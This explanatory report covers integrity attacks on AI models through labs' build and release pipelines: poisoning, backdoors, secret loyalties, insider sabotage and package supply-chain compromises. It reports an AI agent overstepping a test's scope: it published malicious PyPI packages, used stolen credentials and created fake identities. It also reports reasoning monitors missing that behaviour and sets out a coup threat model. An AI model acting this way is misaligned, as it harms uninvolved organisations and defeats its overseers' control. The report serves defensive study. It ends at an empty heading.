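# Tampering with AI models through a lab's own build and release pipeline

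## What a lab's pipeline produces and what it means to tamper with it

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. A company or research institute that makes such models (an AI lab) gathers text, runs training software for weeks or months to set the weights using that text, tests the resulting model, and then offers it to the public with standing instructions and safety filters. The systems that do this work make up the lab's pipeline. Anyone who can alter a step in the pipeline, from inside or outside the lab, may change how the model behaves for every user.

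Engineers discuss a similar problem in ordinary software as supply chain security. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in the update process for SolarWinds network software, and the updates carried it to thousands of companies and the US government. The Google paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites that attack and argues that AI development faces the same kinds of risk, plus some that come from the way models learn.

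### From collected text to a running service

In software engineering, an artifact is any digital object that a pipeline step takes in or puts out, such as a dataset, a code library or a file of weights. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a graded standard for protecting software, defines a build as the process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a build that takes in the datasets, the model's code and the training libraries and puts out the model.

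Suppose a lab wants to make a chatbot model called Heron. Its engineers begin by copying web pages, public code and licensed collections into their own storage. Strangers wrote much of this material, and anyone who can edit a public page can change what the lab copies without touching the lab's systems. Programs then delete duplicates and low-quality pages, and people or other models attach labels. Datasets often change during this copying and cleaning without getting a new version number, so two files with the same name may hold different text.

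Pre-training comes next. The training software gives Heron a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across the whole dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset for the first version of Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, came to 15 trillion tokens. Long runs can crash, so the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. After a failure, the run resumes from the latest good checkpoint.

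At this point Heron can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a good assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model first learns from ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The final behavior depends on which signals the lab chooses and how much each one counts, so a scoring rule deserves the same protection as a dataset.

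Testers then examine the candidate. OpenAI uses automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The resulting artifact is a report. Testing doesn't change Heron's weights, but the lab relies on the report to decide whether to release them, so someone who could alter the tests or the report could get a bad model released without altering the model.

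During packaging, engineers put the chosen checkpoint into a file that production machines can load. They often also shrink the model by rounding its weights to lower precision, which is called quantization, so the file that ships may differ from the one that was tested even if nobody has tampered with it. At release, they add a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and safety filters, which are separate programs or models that screen inputs or outputs. Serving software then loads the package onto many machines and passes users' messages through it.

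Commercial labs publish few of these artifacts. More are public for Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing center CSCS, and for AMD's Instella-MoE. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from every major training stage. The table lists Apertus 1.5's public artifacts beside Heron's. The third column gives a typical arrangement, which varies from lab to lab.

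| Stage | Artifact | Who or what can normally change it | What Xu and colleagues published for Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Raw dataset | Authors of the copied pages and code; data vendors; the lab's data engineers | A list of the training datasets, with versions and licenses |
| Filtering | Cleaned dataset; filtering code | Data engineers; human labelers; labeling programs and models | Data preparation code |
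| Pre-training | Training code and settings; base checkpoint | Training engineers and the jobs they start; maintainers of outside libraries | Training code; base checkpoint |
| Post-training | Example answers; reward signals; later checkpoints | Researchers; hired raters; models that write or grade answers | Example and preference data; a checkpoint for each stage |
| Evaluation | Test sets; test report | Evaluation staff; outside testers; automated graders | Evaluation software and results |
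| Packaging | Release file of weights | Release engineers; conversion software; the build system | Final weights |
| Release | System prompt; safety filters; launch approval | Product and safety teams; managers who approve launches | The chatbot's system prompt; usage policy |
| Serving | Serving software and its settings | Infrastructure engineers; deployment systems; cloud providers | Instructions for people who run the model themselves |

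*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses guidance that counts a step as a stage only if it substantively changes the model. That definition would exclude testing and serving, but both belong in an account of tampering because a change at either point can still alter what users receive.

### Build systems, packages and credentials

An automated build system assembles most of Heron's software. When an engineer edits the filtering code, the edit goes into a shared repository that keeps every earlier version. The build system then fetches the other software that the new version needs, assembles the program, runs tests and puts the result where other machines can download it.

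The build system fetches software in packages, which are bundles of code published for reuse. Heron's training code would import a library such as PyTorch or JAX, and that library imports further packages. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Log4j, a Java package in which researchers found a severe flaw, was as many as twelve layers down in the chain of imports in some programs, and many companies that depended on it had never chosen to use it.

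Each system in the pipeline checks credentials before it acts. A credential is a password, a cryptographic key or an access token (a long random string) that shows its holder may read or change something. Programs need credentials too. A training job uses them to read the dataset and write checkpoints, and a build system uses them to publish software that many machines will run. Anyone who steals a token can do whatever it permits. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary, describes some of the usual precautions at OpenAI, which stored credentials in key-management services, gave researchers temporary access, and required several people to approve infrastructure changes.

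Training is much less orderly than an ordinary software build. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it often consists of improvised steps that no central script records, run across several systems and on specialized hardware that is hard to isolate. Runs are also long and expensive, so many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running. Each of these practices gives intruders, as well as legitimate engineers, another way into the pipeline.

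AI models now take part in this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes research clusters where models run code and use tools, and reports that the company has tightened the isolation of these jobs and reduced standing access rights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that a rogue person and a rogue model inside a lab would have much the same opportunities to tamper, including through synthetic training data, evaluations and the training code.

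### Hashes and digital signatures

So many people and programs handle files in the pipeline that a lab needs a way to tell whether a file has changed. It can check with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the "h" changes that to 185f8db3. Changing one of Heron's weights would alter the file's hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

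A hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the lab stores it. If an intruder replaces both Heron's weights and the hash stored beside them, the comparison still succeeds. A digital signature solves this problem. The release engineer keeps a private key secret and distributes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, and any serving machine can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. Without the private key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the substitute weights.

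Both checks can detect only changes made after hashing or signing. If somebody had poisoned Heron's training data months earlier, the engineer would sign the poisoned weights in good faith and every later check would pass. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, cautions that the same limit applies to hashes and signatures on datasets. They verify a copy against its source but do not cover modifications made before publication.

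### Integrity, and the difference between tampering and theft

Information security traditionally aims to protect the confidentiality, availability and integrity of information. Confidentiality means restricting who may see information, and availability means that people can get at it reliably and on time. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *information security*, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in the policy report *AI Integrity*, say that an AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its behavior.

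Confidentiality, integrity and availability can fail separately. If Heron's service goes down for an afternoon, availability has failed, but the weights are still secret and unaltered. If a thief copies the weights, confidentiality has failed, but Heron's users still get the same answers, and the harm comes from what the thief does with the copy. If an attacker tampers with something inside the pipeline, integrity has failed, and the harm reaches people through the lab's own service and under its own name, even if nothing valuable leaves the lab.

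Some defenses work mainly against either theft or tampering, while others help with both. Limits on outgoing network traffic, which OpenAI also uses to guard unreleased weights, make it harder to steal a huge file but do little to stop someone from altering it. A signature on the weights makes a swap detectable but does not prevent copying. Tight control over who can reach the storage system helps against both theft and tampering. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received less attention than availability or confidentiality, because outages cost a company revenue immediately and the research organization RAND has already produced a detailed framework for confidentiality. They acknowledge that labs also have reputational reasons to prevent tampering. Those reasons are arguably weaker where customers cannot detect it.

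### Sabotage, subversion and backdoors

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants from the model. Model sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or slower and more expensive to run. Model subversion embeds malicious behavior so that the model serves the attacker's ends. A sabotaged Heron would write poor code for everyone, while a subverted Heron might write good code with a deliberate weakness that the attacker knows how to exploit.

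A steady political slant is the easiest form of subversion to find, because testers can detect it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a file name or signs that the model is working in a government codebase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testers who do not know the trigger can run a large test set and find nothing wrong. The most ambitious form is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests across many situations.

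Banerjee and Aarne regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring, which is plausible for a broad decline in performance but less so for a narrow one. The joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC lists attacks that degrade performance only in specific aspects or on specific categories of data, and a lab would have to be testing the affected skill to notice. The guidance also classes a general loss of performance as "availability poisoning", whereas *AI Integrity* treats it as a failure of integrity.

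### How far a change travels, and why it is hard to see

Every machine that serves Heron loads a copy of the same weights, so a change made before the copying reaches every customer. An honest mistake at OpenAI shows how quickly a change can spread. On April 24, 2025, the company began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The automated tests had looked good and the trial users had liked the model, though some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, as a quick remedy, and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. Nobody had tampered with the update, but it passed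 through the same gates that a malicious change would have to pass.

Changes can also travel from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew over several model generations. The main source was a reward signal for one optional personality, "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only under that personality, yet the habit spread to answers without it, and creature words turned up in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI had begun training that model before finding the cause, and had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

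An investigator can compare two versions of ordinary source code and read the difference. If someone deletes the line that makes a banking program require a second approval, the comparison shows the missing line, and a competent reviewer knows what it did. Weights can't be read this way, because training spreads what a model learns over all its parameters (70 billion in the larger Apertus model), and an ordinary round of training shifts many of them slightly. No single number stands for "flatter the user" or "mention goblins". Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that people cannot predict what a model may do by analyzing its weights, and that watching its behavior covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

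Crude tampering is an exception. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who sets blocks of weights to zero or adds random noise leaves traces, because zeros are visible and noise raises the model's error sharply above the level in the lab's saved records. Researchers who study a model's internal workings can also sometimes find backdoors that outside testing misses. Usually, though, a lab that compares hashes will learn that Heron's weights have changed but not what the change does. OpenAI found its goblins differently, by comparing answers from training with and without the creature words and checking which reward signal favored them. It could do this because it still had the answers and the reward signals and knew which words to count.

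## Authorized and unauthorized changes, and who could make them

A hash can show that Heron's weights have changed, but not whether the person who changed them was authorized to. Engineers routinely change a lab's data, code and weights, so Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity, freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications, works only if somebody can tell the engineers' changes from an attacker's. Checking whether the computer system permitted a change isn't enough, because the system also permits changes made by an attacker using a stolen password.

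### One change made by four different actors

Suppose somebody replaces a file of example answers in Heron's post-training data, and Heron learns from the new file to recommend one company's products.

An intruder might use a data engineer's stolen password to add a file to the lab's storage system. The system would accept the file, though nobody at the lab gave the intruder permission. Whether a change is authorized therefore has to depend on who makes it rather than which account they use.

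The engineer might also make the change herself, for a payment from the company that benefits. The system has identified her correctly, and editing that dataset is part of her job, but she has no permission to edit it for this purpose. File permissions can't restrict the purpose of an edit, and the law is unsettled too. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. As far as they know, though, no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

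Suppose the lab's chief executive tells the engineer to replace the file and keep quiet about it. The chief executive decides what her job includes and has approved the purpose. If "authorized" means "approved by the company", and the chief executive speaks for the company, then the change is authorized, even though Heron's users are no better off than when the intruder made it. The board, the law and the lab's published promises all limit what a chief executive may approve, but these limits leave open who decides what the company has approved. When xAI described a 2025 change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok as unauthorized, outsiders had little evidence besides the company's word.

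Under Banerjee and Aarne's definition, a secret modification breaks integrity no matter who ordered it, so the definition covers the executive's order. Read literally, it also covers reward signals and filtering code that labs keep confidential for ordinary commercial reasons, and filtering methods that the same report recommends hiding from attackers. The executive's order differs because it hides the change from the people whose job is to check it. A more workable test would count a change as authorized if someone with the relevant role made it, for a purpose within that role, through a procedure the lab had already set, and with a record that its reviewers can see. The executive's order fails on the procedure and the record. An executive who can rewrite the procedure could still make almost any change pass, so someone outside that executive's control, such as a board committee or an external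 auditor, would have to approve changes to the procedure itself.

Finally, an AI agent might replace the file. Its task is to raise Heron's score on a test of shopping advice, it has access to the dataset, and the new file raises the score. Nobody told it to leave the file alone. Instructions rarely list every file that is off limits, so the agent has to rely on whatever judgment its training produced, whereas an employee would have a contract and some sense of what the employer would object to. An agent's authority should extend only to its task, not to everything its credentials let it access, but engineers then have to specify where the task ends.

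### Who might try

Banerjee and Aarne identify four kinds of threat actor and judge how likely each is to attack a model's integrity. They judge this by motive, ability and deterrence, because there are too few known attacks to estimate likelihood from past cases. One of the four is a misaligned AI agent, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

| Threat actor | Judgment in *AI Integrity* | Reasons to expect an attack | What holds the actor back |
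|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Most likely | Strategic motives; large budgets; a record of attacks on nuclear programs and industrial control systems | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if identified |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Legitimate access; knowledge of the systems and of gaps in monitoring | Criminal prosecution; civil liability |
| Misaligned AI agents | Current models probably lack the ability; models may gain it in the near future | A chance to pass their goals on to successor models, which AI increasingly helps to build | Limited ability; retraining or retirement if caught |
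| Terrorist organizations | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed | Influence over millions of users; damage to military systems | Small budgets and modest skills, which favor crude poisoning of public data; military retaliation |

These categories overlap, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, arguing that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. They acknowledge one possible exception, in which an attacker biases a model that investors use and trades ahead of its advice. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They also worry about junior researchers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less attention.

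The public record doesn't match the ranking well. The incidents below involve an intern and a company's own AI models, not a foreign state. That may only reflect what becomes public, since a state that succeeded would try to stay hidden and a lab that caught one might not announce it. The judgment about AI agents has become outdated faster. No public case shows a model tampering with its successor, but models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests.

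### Secret loyalties and the argument about executives

An executive would gain the most from tampering that gives a model a secret loyalty. Someone instills this loyalty deliberately, on behalf of a person or organization that researchers call the principal. A shop's chatbot that openly favors the shop's products doesn't have a secret loyalty, because customers know it serves the shop.

Researchers classify secret loyalties by how widely they activate, from a single password to every conversation, and by how wide a range of actions the model takes, from one fixed response to whatever it judges would help the principal. Heron might insert a particular flaw into code whenever it sees a certain phrase, which is narrow on both counts. It might promote one firm's cloud service whenever hosting comes up, which is a fairly broad trigger with a narrow action. With a loyalty that was broad on both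 counts, it would look for chances to help its principal in everything it did and choose its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models at or near this extreme and call the narrow kind basic backdoors.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to install such loyalties, because of the power they already have. For example, a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the best models, citing productivity or legal risk, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Banerjee and Aarne add Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Executives sustained those frauds for years, but each fraud needed the help or silence of many employees, and each was eventually exposed.

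Forethought's next premise is that automation will remove those employees. It grants that in 2025 it would have been very hard to install a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed, because the work required many hours from skilled people. If AI systems did that work, an executive could direct them instead. Labs have moved in this direction. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Anthropic's coding tool, who reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. But writing code is only part of building a model, and the premise would be much weaker if even a few independent people could see the training runs.

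The AI workers would also have to obey. Forethought imagines a lab that trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because management thinks further ethical limits would hurt productivity. This step is easier to block than the others. A lab can train its models to refuse to install secret loyalties, as Forethought recommends. An executive would then have to retrain them first and hide that change too. Instructions to an AI worker also leave a written record, unless the executive can turn off logging.

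From there, Forethought argues, each loyal generation of models could build the next, until governments and armies were using them and the principal could seize power. Forethought expects detection methods to improve as well, but it also expects outside auditors to have weaker AI than the leading lab, or too little access to its models and data. But later training may weaken a loyalty that someone inserted early, and a principal who controls one lab doesn't control its rivals, so a government that buys from several labs can use their models to check each other. Forethought recommends buying from several providers for critical systems and considers the danger much greater if one project pulls far ahead.

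The coup requires all of these steps, so it is less likely than any single step. A lab can accept much less of the argument and still conclude that its security should constrain its own leaders. The first premise is already true at many companies, and the second becomes more plausible as AI takes over research. Forethought calls for security that is "robust against senior executives", which is worth building even if an AI-enabled coup seems far-fetched.

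### The ByteDance intern

The insider at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was much more junior. In October 2024, after a story about the incident spread on Chinese social media, the company said that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reported that the company denied any effect on its online services or commercial projects. ByteDance also said it was an exaggeration that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and cost millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) described some posts that put the damage as high as $10 million.

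ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave a full account only two years later, after raising nearly $30 million for a startup. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, compares his version with that of former colleagues. Tian admits that he stopped or stalled a fellow intern's programs about five times over about ten days. He says the other intern had been taking resources and shutting down colleagues' jobs, that complaints to the team's leader achieved nothing, and that he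 didn't want the computing power for himself. The colleagues, three of whom gave their names, say the interference lasted four months. They say it affected a small research project and then Goku, a video-generation project important to the company's strategy, while Tian attended meetings where the team tried to find the fault. Their version also conflicts with ByteDance's statement, which mentioned two months and no harm to official projects. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when the article appeared.

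If the colleagues are right, the interference lasted because it looked like an ordinary technical fault. Faulty hardware, bad data, a wrong setting or a bug can also make a few machines among many malfunction, and each takes time to rule out. On July 30, the team found altered code on a single machine by chance. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day colleagues found more suspect code in Tian's own directory. The records could therefore identify a suspect, but apparently nobody had checked them while the training kept failing. Nothing in either account suggests that a tampered model reached the public.

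The lawsuit had not ended as of October 13, 2026. The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and 凤凰网 reported that the appeal was pending. Tian says he accepts the sum, which he describes as three years of internship pay plus some legal costs. 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on a copy of a ruling, that the court also ordered him to forfeit his wages. In the same report, Tian calls his actions a vigilante act and concedes that they were wrong.

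Another Beijing case ended far more harshly. *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina, reports that an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, in the city's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. Wang also had to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half what the first court ordered Tian to pay.

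### Claude and the Python package index

The clearest public example of an AI agent exceeding its task comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. It later found a fourth incident.

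The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was asked to retrieve hidden information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had run the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany its released models.

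In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation on September 9. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning, but Anthropic now attributes this to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning that the model was willing to risk harm to finish the task.

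The best support for this comes from reruns in which researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the surrounding context, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

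These results make an honest misunderstanding hard to believe, but they don't establish that the model knew the truth. Anthropic says its study of the model's internal activity gives only weak evidence of a mismatch with what the model wrote, and it found no single root cause in training. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the figures to predict behavior. Anthropic is also judging its own product, but METR, an outside evaluation group, has agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

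The instructions in these tests didn't state which systems were in scope. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead far less often. Clear limits can evidently restrain some models, though Mythos 5 responded less to warnings of a different kind.

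Banerjee and Aarne's misaligned agent tampers to protect its own goals. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, so an agent can do serious unauthorized damage without a plot. But the lack of concealment may not be typical. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code.

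### Two-person rules, separate duties and logs

Under a two-person rule, a sensitive action goes ahead only after two authorized people approve it. If Heron's release engineer wants to put new weights into service, the release software waits for a colleague to approve from another account. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this rule for deploying models, changing datasets and updating data filters, and a draft of the SL5 security level calls it dual authorization. The rule stops an intruder who has stolen only one account, or a bribed engineer or stray AI agent acting alone. Both approvers must be people, though, because an agent that can invent identities could supply its own second approval, and a second copy of the same model may share the first one's biases.

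The second person also needs evidence to judge the model by. Heron's approver relies on the test report and the records of how engineers produced the model. If neither shows a problem, two honest people will approve a poisoned model.

Separation of duties divides a process so that no single role covers all of it. The engineers who edit Heron's training data can't run its safety tests, and the testers can't release it. This mainly limits insiders and any intruder or agent using their credentials. Tighter limits on who could log in to colleagues' machines might have prevented much of the trouble at ByteDance. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that splitting up knowledge by dividing the teams that filter data lowers productivity, may produce worse filters, and leaves power with the few people who understand the whole system.

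A log can deter people who expect to be caught and help investigators afterward, but it doesn't stop anyone by itself. To resist tampering, it needs storage that allows new entries but not edits, such as write-once drives, and the people it covers shouldn't control it. Banerjee and Aarne want deployment logs to record who approved a model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. For AI agents, a log of actions is more useful than a log of explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior.

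Collusion defeats a two-person rule, and it is easier when the first person can choose the second. Suppose that one engineer in a hundred would help with a secret change. A corrupt engineer who can choose among 50 colleagues has about a 40% chance of having at least one who is willing, although asking around is risky. If software picks the approver at random, the chance falls to 1%. Both figures assume that the engineers decide independently, which they would not if the chief executive ordered all of them to help.

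An executive may not need to persuade anyone, because someone with the power to waive the rule, appoint the approver or turn off the log can defeat all three controls. These controls constrain a lab's leaders only if the software enforces them, no one person can disable them, and a copy of the log goes to someone the executive can't fire. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expects removal to be harder once a lab has put them in place and justified them well.

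These controls slow work down. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their proposed measures carry "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. If Heron's team changes its datasets 100 times a week and each change waits three hours for a reviewer, the waits add up to 300 hours a week, and hurried reviewers will start approving changes they haven't read. Delay can also be harmful. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday to curb its flattery, the bad version would have kept running longer if the change had needed an approver who didn't answer the phone. A lab can allow emergency overrides, but an attacker can use them too, so someone has to review every use soon afterward. It also makes sense to reserve the two-person rule for rare actions with wide effects, such as releasing a model, and to rely on logs and narrow permissions for everyday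 experiments.

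## Compromised software packages and stolen credentials

The controls on Heron's engineers work only if nobody else is using their accounts. An intruder with two stolen accounts can satisfy a two-person rule alone. The intruder may not need to break into the lab to get the accounts, because the lab's build system downloads and runs outside software every day. In 2026 attackers twice planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and malicious packages twice reached machines at OpenAI.

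Both attacks on LiteLLM are relevant to model tampering because a frontier lab's pipeline depends on the same kinds of packages, tokens and automated release jobs. LiteLLM's maker is not a frontier lab, however, and although both attacks stole credentials, neither is known to have altered a model.

### How a build comes to trust a stranger's account

A maintainer is a person or team that looks after a package and publishes new versions. Most JavaScript packages are published through npm, an index similar to PyPI, where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package. Each index checks that whoever uploads a new version holds a valid credential for that package, but neither requires an expert to read the code first.

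Suppose Heron's filtering code uses a package that splits text into sentences, and the engineers have set the build to use the latest version. At the next build, the build system downloads whatever the maintainer's account published last and runs it with the same permissions as the lab's own code. It does the same for any packages that this one depends on. Whoever controls the maintainer's account can therefore run code in Heron's build, even though the maintainer may not know that Heron uses the package.

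If the build installs 300 packages and two people can publish each one, it relies on 600 accounts outside the lab. Suppose an attacker has a one in 5,000 chance of hijacking any given account in a year. If the chances are independent, there is about an 11% chance that an attacker gains control of at least one of the lab's packages that year. The numbers are invented, but they show why the lab can face a substantial risk even if the average maintainer is careful.

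Build systems attract thieves because they hold credentials for many of a lab's other systems. Heron's build runs at night, when nobody is there to type a password, so engineers often store those credentials where the build's programs can read them. A malicious package that runs briefly during the build can copy the credentials without changing Heron's software, so the tests still pass. The thief can use the credentials later, and if any of them allows writing to the dataset or the checkpoint store, the thief can tamper with the model.

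### Two precedents

The SolarWinds intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, changed the company's software while the build system was assembling it. A reviewer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered software, and customers' machines accepted it as a genuine update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it in 2020. Of these, the intruders went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

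XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, relied on the judgment of a tired volunteer maintainer. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, the contributor used the access that came with that role, rather than stolen credentials, to publish a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker access to many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long.

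### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets a programmer call more than 100 AI models through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway for their staff's prompts and the models' answers, so a machine running it probably holds keys to several paid AI services.

The March attack began with Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. According to Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations*, attackers used a leaked automation token to take over Trivy's release process. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a safety check, and the tampered scanner gave the attackers the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, and adds that attackers published malicious versions of a second package, telnyx.

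On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, apparently bypassing the company's pipeline. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source repository, so anyone reviewing the source would have missed the attack, as in the SolarWinds attack.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three causes of the compromise. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could reach credentials meant for the publishing step. Those credentials were long-lived and were stored there as ordinary settings. The build also did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it used the tampered one.

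Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. An NHS England cyber alert gives the same start time but says PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their machines.

The number of victims is even less certain. In August the security company CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organizations that "may have been potentially affected", with about 434,000 software pipelines exposed. Codekeeper reports that CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure, not proof that any particular organization was breached.

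The second figure, CloudSEK's 434,000, may count files rather than pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 files. Of these, 118,829 were data dumps from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. The file and domain totals are both close to CloudSEK's. If 434,000 is a count of files, the number of affected pipelines would be much smaller, since one busy pipeline could have produced many of the dumps.

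LiteLLM paused releases while it rebuilt its pipeline, and resumed them on March 30 with version 1.83.0. The new pipeline separated tests and security scans from publishing. The company replaced the affected keys, began pinning its build tools to specific versions, and planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of outside packages. It also began moving to publishing credentials that expire and to signed releases, so that users could reject a package uploaded with a stolen token. Veria Labs, a security firm, audited the code, and LiteLLM set up a program that pays outsiders who report supply chain flaws.

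### LiteLLM in October 2026

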